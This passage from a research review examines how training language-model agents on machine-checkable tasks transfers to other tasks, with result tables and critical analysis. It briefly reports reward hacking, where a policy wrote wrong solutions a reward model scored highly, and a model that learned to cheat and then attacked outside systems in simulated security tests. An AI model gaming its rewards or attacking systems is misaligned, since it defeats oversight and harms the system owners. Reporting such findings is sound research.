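DRACO's judge reads the transcript but can't check anything for itself. In the payments example, it would have to infer from the agent's output that the coworker list had a second page. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) describes alternatives ranging from models that follow a fixed series of checks to judges that are agents themselves. An agent judge could open the contacts app, fetch the second page and find the missing coworker.

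DRACO partly fills the gap that Gupta and Joshi found in research on training agents with faulty verifiers, since it trains an agent on an imperfect judge's verdicts and compares two judges. Gandhi and colleagues list earlier methods that train on changing rubrics without outcomes, although these give each attempt a single score. DRACO didn't vary the judge's error rate alone, so it can't show how much error an agent's training can tolerate. It also provides no evidence about training with agentic judges, which would probably cost more. DRACO already needs about 20 judge calls for every group of six attempts.

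## Transfer from checkable training tasks to other tasks

Programs can check routes, puzzles and purchases exactly, but they can't check most advice, research or writing. DRACO dealt with this by training an agent on a judge's verdicts. A developer could instead train an agent on tasks with exact verifiers and rely on transfer, which is a change in performance on kinds of tasks the agent wasn't trained on.

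Transfer can cover very different distances. Suppose a developer trains a model to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The model might then do better on:

- new instances, such as a larger set of cities
- new task families, such as packing a knapsack or solving an algebra problem
- new environments, such as an online shop, where the agent has different observations and actions
- tasks with no programmatic verifier, such as advising someone which cities are worth visiting.

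G1 and Forge mainly test new task families, and Verifiable Process Rewards (VPR) also tests new environments. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) concentrate on new environments. All five studies score the new tasks with answer keys or other programs, so none directly tests transfer to tasks without exact checks.

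### From graph problems to other subjects

Guo and colleagues tested G1 on two other collections of graph problems, GraphWiz and GraphArena, which contain unfamiliar tasks and graphs. GraphArena also gives its nodes people's names instead of numbers. Tests less similar to the training included classifying scientific papers, predicting citations between them, solving mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH), and answering multiple-choice questions across many subjects (MMLU-Pro). The warm-up columns show the models after supervised training on worked graph solutions but before reinforcement learning.

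| Accuracy in % | 3B, untrained | 3B, warm-up | 3B, G1 | 7B, untrained | 7B, warm-up | 7B, G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphWiz | 36.4 | – | 50.1 | 44.7 | – | 57.1 |
| GraphArena | 14.9 | – | 24.8 | 28.8 | – | 41.1 |
| Citation networks | 65.7 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 87.3 |
| GSM8K | 82.0 | 75.4 | 79.3 | 86.3 | 83.9 | 87.5 |
| MATH | 62.2 | 56.0 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 65.8 | 71.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 38.5 | 34.9 | 37.1 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 48.6 |

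Training transferred to other graph problems, with gains of 10 to 14 points, but the 7B model dropped from 76.1% to 72.6% on GraphWiz's NP-complete tasks. An older model with supervised training on GraphWiz data scored 49.6% on GraphWiz but only 0.9% on GraphArena, so little of what it had learned carried over to the new format.

On the citation networks, the 3B model's entire gain came from the warm-up. The same warm-up lowered the 7B model's score by 12 points, but reinforcement learning then raised it above its starting level. The warm-up also lowered every mathematics and MMLU-Pro score. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model scored 1 to 3 points higher on these tests than before the warm-up, while the 3B model scored up to 3 points lower. These results support the claim that graph training does little damage to performance on other tasks, but they are weak evidence that it makes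 a model better at mathematics.

The 7B model's accuracy on the economics questions in MMLU-Pro rose from 46.9% to 68.8%, although its overall score rose by less than 3 points. Gains like this are hard to interpret because the model was trained on graph problems, which don't teach economics. The training may have changed how the model works through a question or presents its answer.

The model trained only on Hard and Challenging graph tasks was also tested on new task families. It scored 69.4% on Easy tasks and 70.6% on Medium ones, compared with 45.7% and 30.2% for the untrained 3B model. But a model that had only the warm-up scored 65.6% and 67.6%. If this run also began from the warm-up, as the main one did, reinforcement learning added only 3 to 4 points on the easier tasks.

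### Forge compared with training on mathematics

A model's score on tasks outside its training set can rise simply because it has had more training, whatever the content. To test whether the content matters, researchers need a control trained on something else. Li and colleagues trained the same 7B model on mathematics as a control, and trained another model on both mathematics and the Forge problems.

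| Score in % | Untrained | Forge | Mathematics | Both | Supervised on Forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOR-Bench (logic) | 42.9 | 44.1 | 45.9 | 46.6 | 30.1 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 74.6 | 77.4 | 75.0 | 66.2 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 30.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 33.3 | 37.4 | 33.8 | 38.9 | 18.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 79.3 | 55.8 |
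| Average | 50.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 54.2 | 38.4 |

Training on Forge raised the average by 3.2 points and training on mathematics raised it by 3.5, so most of the gain doesn't seem specific to optimization problems. Training on both added another 0.3 points, though that run had a larger pool of training data.

The largest gain, 6.1 points, was on IFEval, which asks for text that meets conditions a program can check, such as a word limit. Li and colleagues suggest that practice with constraints on optimization problems helps a model follow instructions. However, mathematics training raised the IFEval score by 7.0 points, and a Forge run with a binary reward raised it by 4.8, so the improvement probably comes from something these runs share. It may also depend on the starting model. *NP-Engine*, the earlier version of the project, reports that the same kind of training often made the standard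 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse at following instructions and formatting answers, so Li and colleagues switched to another version of the model.

The science gain looks more specific to Forge, at 4.1 points against 0.5 for mathematics. But the percentages fit a test of 198 questions, so 4.1 points is only eight questions. The science score also ranged from 31.3% to 37.9% across six runs on the travelling salesman problem alone that differed only in the mix and order of easy and hard instances.

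Li and colleagues also claim that the diversity of training tasks matters more for transfer than the quantity of data. The outside averages after training on different numbers of problem types were:

| Problem types in training | Outside average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% |
| 1 (travelling salesman) | 52.9% |
| 3 | 53.0% |
| 5 | 52.9% |
| 7 | 53.1% |
| 10 | 53.6% |

Training on the travelling salesman problem alone produced 2.5 of the 3.2 points. Adding nine more problem types contributed the other 0.7, while changing the mix and order of instances in the travelling salesman runs moved the average by up to 1.4. More diversity may help, but these differences are too small to show that it does.

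The choice of reward appeared to have a larger effect. The outside average was 51.1% with a binary reward for validity and 53.6% with the graded reward. More than half of this difference comes from the science test, which is noisy, as shown above.

Supervised training on Forge solutions lowered the average by 12 points. The supervised model scored 18.7% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% or so expected from random guessing among four options. It probably often failed to give an answer that the grader could read, so some of the apparent loss of knowledge may be a failure to use the expected answer format.

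### Adding puzzles to mathematics training

Yuan and colleagues tested whether adding VPR's puzzles to ordinary mathematics training helps. They began with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without the usual training as an assistant, and trained three copies for 100 updates each. One copy trained only on mathematics. The other two also trained on Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper, one with an outcome reward and the other with VPR's reward for every move.

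| Score in % | Untrained | Mathematics | Mathematics and games, outcome reward | Mathematics and games, VPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.7 | 91.4 | 91.9 | 92.5 |
| MATH-500 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 17.7 | 22.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 19.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.0 | 35.5 | 38.1 | 38.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 14.7 | 43.7 | 54.2 | 58.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 17.0 | 57.6 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
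| Average | 29.47 | 49.34 | 51.32 | 52.75 |

Answer format matters here too. The untrained model scored 7% on GPQA-Diamond, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it can't have been answering most questions in a usable form. Mathematics training raised the overall average by nearly 20 points, but 14 of those points came from GPQA-Diamond, BBH and MMLU-Pro, where the untrained scores were suspiciously low. Much of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to give its answers in a usable form.

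Comparing the trained models with each other avoids most of this problem. The model trained with VPR scored 3.4 points higher than the one trained on mathematics alone. Adding games with an outcome reward accounted for 2.0 of those points, and rewarding each move accounted for the other 1.4.

The 2.0 points combine the effects of the games and of extra training. Every model trained on 512 mathematics responses per update. The two game-playing models trained on at least 128 more, and the exact number varied because Yuan and colleagues matched only the number of responses at the first move. Giving the mathematics model extra mathematics problems would have made a fairer control.

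The 1.4 points come mostly from the two AIME competitions, where VPR beat the outcome reward by about two questions out of 60. VPR also led by almost 4 points on BBH but trailed by 2 on MMLU-Pro. With one training run per method, these results show at most that rewarding every move in the games didn't hurt general reasoning and may have helped a little.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the models in two agent environments that none had trained on.

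| | Untrained | Mathematics | Mathematics and games, outcome reward | Mathematics and games, VPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, success | 1.3% | 11.6% | 11.0% | 16.1% |
| WebShop, partial score | 8.3% | 21.8% | 32.8% | 42.0% |
| WebShop, exact success | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

On ALFWorld, mathematics training alone produced most of the gain. VPR added 4.5 points, while training on games with an outcome reward added nothing. On WebShop, the model trained with VPR bought products that met more of the requirements, but almost never one that met them all. Its exact success rate rose from 0.9% to 1.3%, which isn't meaningful because the rate varied by about 0.8 points between repeated tests. VPR training on customer-service tasks also brought no clear gain in the unseen telecom domain.

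### A step judge trained on graph problems

A verifier can transfer too. In *Rewarding Graph Reasoning Process makes LLMs more Generalized Reasoners*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model, GraphPRM, on 13 kinds of graph problem. Human labels for reasoning steps are expensive, but a program can produce them automatically for graph problems. For example, to find the diameter of a graph (the greatest distance between any two nodes), a standard algorithm computes the shortest path between every pair of nodes and takes the longest. Putting each operation into words gives a series of correct steps. The program then makes incorrect steps by adding a nonexistent edge, misdescribing the graph or miscalculating a distance. Peng and colleagues labelled further steps by searching over possible solutions.

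Using GraphPRM to choose among several answers from Qwen2.5-7B improved performance on the 13 graph tasks by 9%. Peng and colleagues report that it also improved results on four mathematics datasets, including GSM8K and MATH-500. This suggests that a judge could learn to recognise faulty steps in a subject where labels are easy to obtain and then do so in another.

Sampling several answers can raise accuracy even with a simple majority vote, so GraphPRM's contribution depends on how much better it selects answers than such methods do. Choosing among a few answers is also less demanding than providing a training reward. In the VeriGate experiments, a policy trained only on a process reward model's scores learned to write wrong solutions that the reward model scored highly.

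### Qwen models and leaked questions

G1, Forge and VPR all used models from the Qwen family for these tests. Some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random, and researchers still dispute why. A gain on MATH-500 after training on graphs could therefore come partly from reinforcement learning itself rather than from anything the model learned about graphs. The mathematics control in Forge doesn't rule this out because it used the same model.

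Contamination is a related problem. If a model saw the benchmark questions and answers before this training, the training might only make it better at recalling them. The graph problems and puzzles avoid this because a program generates new ones, but the outside tests could still be contaminated. Forge and VPR both use MATH-500, and an earlier Qwen model could complete many of its problems word for word.

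Newer exam questions are less likely to have leaked into training data. VPR scored 3.4 points higher than mathematics training alone on the 2024 AIME exam, but only 0.3 points higher on the 2025 exam. Contamination might produce this pattern, but so might chance, since 3.4 points on a 30-question exam is about one question.

### Transfer between agent environments

A new environment changes what the agent has to do as well as the subject of the questions. The agent may have to read long web pages instead of short room descriptions, or work out for itself which commands are valid.

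Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items from recipes, as in Minecraft) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). They first tested whether training only on easier tasks improved scores on harder ones in the same environment. In WebShop, it raised the 7B model's score on harder tasks from 17.4 to 77.5, compared with 81.9 after training on all the tasks. The gain in SearchQA was smaller, from 10.4 to 21.1.

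They then trained a separate copy in each environment and tested it in the other four. These are the 7B model's scores:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
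| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Scores rose in 15 of the 20 unfamiliar combinations, and in 13 for the 3B model. But the average gain in a new environment was only 3.4 points, compared with 41 in the environment where the model trained.

Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, plausibly because both environments require the agent to search and pick out details from long results. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained agent typed the entire shopping instruction into the search box, while the SearchQA-trained agent searched for the key details. But the same training lowered the ALFWorld score by almost 10 points.

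The sharpest loss came after BabyAI training, when the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues believe that the agent came to rely on this list and then struggled to choose valid actions without it. This can't be the whole explanation, because BabyAI training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36. The 3B model's ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5, while the 7B model's rose slightly. These differences between the models make it hard to predict from the environments alone which combinations will lower scores.

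Training in one environment after another worked better than relying on transfer. After WebShop training, further training on TextCraft brought the 7B model's TextCraft score to 82.5, slightly above the 80.9 from training on TextCraft alone, and left its WebShop score almost unchanged at 86.3. Training on all five environments in turn gave results comparable to training on a mixture of them. However, the order affected scores in environments not used for training. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order, possibly because BabyAI's more detailed feedback makes it easier to start with.

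### What makes an environment worth training in

Liu and colleagues asked which training environments best preserve an agent's abilities elsewhere. They used the model Llama-3.1-8B with WebShop, Sokoban, ALFWorld and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory). The model almost never succeeded on WebShop or SciWorld, so they prepared two better starting points. One had a short period of reinforcement learning on WebShop, and the other had supervised training on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

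From the second starting point, every outside score fell. The table also gives the two properties that Liu and colleagues think matter. State information richness is how much the agent has to read, measured by average observation length. Planning complexity is the length of the plan a task needs, measured by the average number of steps per attempt.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt |
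|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting point) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% | – | – |
| ALFWorld | – | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 1,572 | 42.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0% | – | 9.0% | 13.8% | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | – | 13.0% | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | – | 2,851 | 43.5 |

Training on SciWorld or Sokoban, which combine long observations with long attempts, hurt performance on other tasks the least overall. Realism and resemblance to the new environment seemed to matter less than these lengths. SciWorld is similar to ALFWorld but harder, yet training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved more SciWorld ability than training on ALFWorld did.

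Four environments are too few to show which of their many differences is responsible. The measure of planning complexity is also rough, because a failed attempt counts as 50 steps, the maximum. An environment where the starting model usually fails will therefore score as complex even if successful plans are short.

The differences in transfer may also depend on how much the model learned in training. SciWorld training raised SciWorld success by only 20 points, while ALFWorld training raised ALFWorld success by 61 and hurt performance on other tasks the most. Liu and colleagues therefore trained longer on Sokoban, until the model's Sokoban score had risen by 68 points. This model still did better on WebShop than the ALFWorld-trained one (36.9% against 30.5%). But on SciWorld it fell to 9.7%, no better than the ALFWorld-trained model and worse than the WebShop-trained one. Part of Sokoban's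 apparent advantage therefore came from the model having learned less in the shorter training run.

To test the effect of information richness, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training attempts. For example, a household agent might read that a monitor in the room shows a shopping page, followed by the page's text. The task, available actions and reward stayed the same. Compared with training without the added text, 11 of 15 outside scores across both starting points were higher, 3 were lower and 1 was unchanged, with an average gain of 2.8 points. For the first starting point, the paper reports larger percentage gains than its scores imply. The extra text reduced the decline in outside scores but did not produce positive transfer, since 14 of the 15 scores remained below their starting values.

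The intervention shows that adding distracting text can help, but not that adding useful information would. If short observations were the problem, ALFWorld should have benefited most. From the second starting point, its outside scores rose by an average of only 1.2 points, while those of WebShop, whose observations were already long, rose by 4.4. The benefit may come from learning to ignore irrelevant text. Liu and colleagues didn't vary planning complexity, so the evidence for that property remains correlational.

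Two choices about the model had larger effects. One was supervised training beforehand, which reduced losses in the environments it covered. After Sokoban training, WebShop success fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without the supervised training and from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. Losses grew in Sokoban, which the supervised training did not cover. After WebShop training, Sokoban success barely changed without the supervised training but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it.

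The other choice was whether the model reasoned step by step before acting. After ALFWorld training from the second starting point, it succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without. Training on Sokoban raised the model's score there by 61 points without reasoning and 36 with it, but the model without reasoning did worse in all three other environments. The models without reasoning were both trained and tested that way, so their worse results in other environments could come from poorer learning, from having to answer immediately, or from both.

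### Why the two agent studies disagree

Training on ALFWorld can either improve or worsen performance on WebShop. It raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3 in Xi and colleagues' experiments. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, it lowered WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.2% in one comparison and from 38.3% to 30.5% in another.

The models' starting points probably explain part of this. Xi and colleagues began with models that had no special training in any of the five environments, so practice in one could teach them general habits, such as giving valid commands and continuing until the task is done. Liu and colleagues had already trained their model on some of the environments where they later tested it, so it could lose skills specific to those environments.

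The study that found mostly gains also used a different model family (Qwen) from the one that found mostly losses (Llama). Neither study tested the other's family, and they measured performance differently, so the cause of the difference in results remains unclear. Repeating the same training from matching starting points in both families would help identify it.

### Transfer to open-ended work

IFEval is the closest of these tests to open-ended work because the model writes free text, but a program checks only the stated conditions. A dull essay of the right length passes, so a higher IFEval score doesn't show that the writing improved. Similarly, a correct answer to a multiple-choice economics question is weak evidence that a model would give someone good advice on a mortgage.

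In the medical runs with rubrics, the trained model's answers improved on the listed criteria, but strong judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. Progress on what a verifier can check therefore doesn't guarantee progress on everything else, even within one subject.

Bad habits can transfer as well. The Anthropic model trained on exploitable environments learned to cheat there and later attacked outside systems in simulated security evaluations. Xi and colleagues found a milder problem when they used GPT-5-mini to sort their agents' failures. In more than a tenth of failures in every setting, the agent stuck with an early conclusion without checking it. On SearchQA, more than a fifth of failures involved guessing or making things up, whether or not the agent had trained on it. These mistakes can be caught with the answer key on SearchQA, but they could easily go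 unnoticed on an open-ended research task.

Researchers could test transfer directly by training one copy of a model on graph problems and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then having experts compare the copies' reports or advice without knowing which copy wrote them. The experts would need to judge accuracy and usefulness as well as style, because training can change the length and layout of an answer without improving its content. Including the original model in the comparison would show whether either kind of training had made the work worse.
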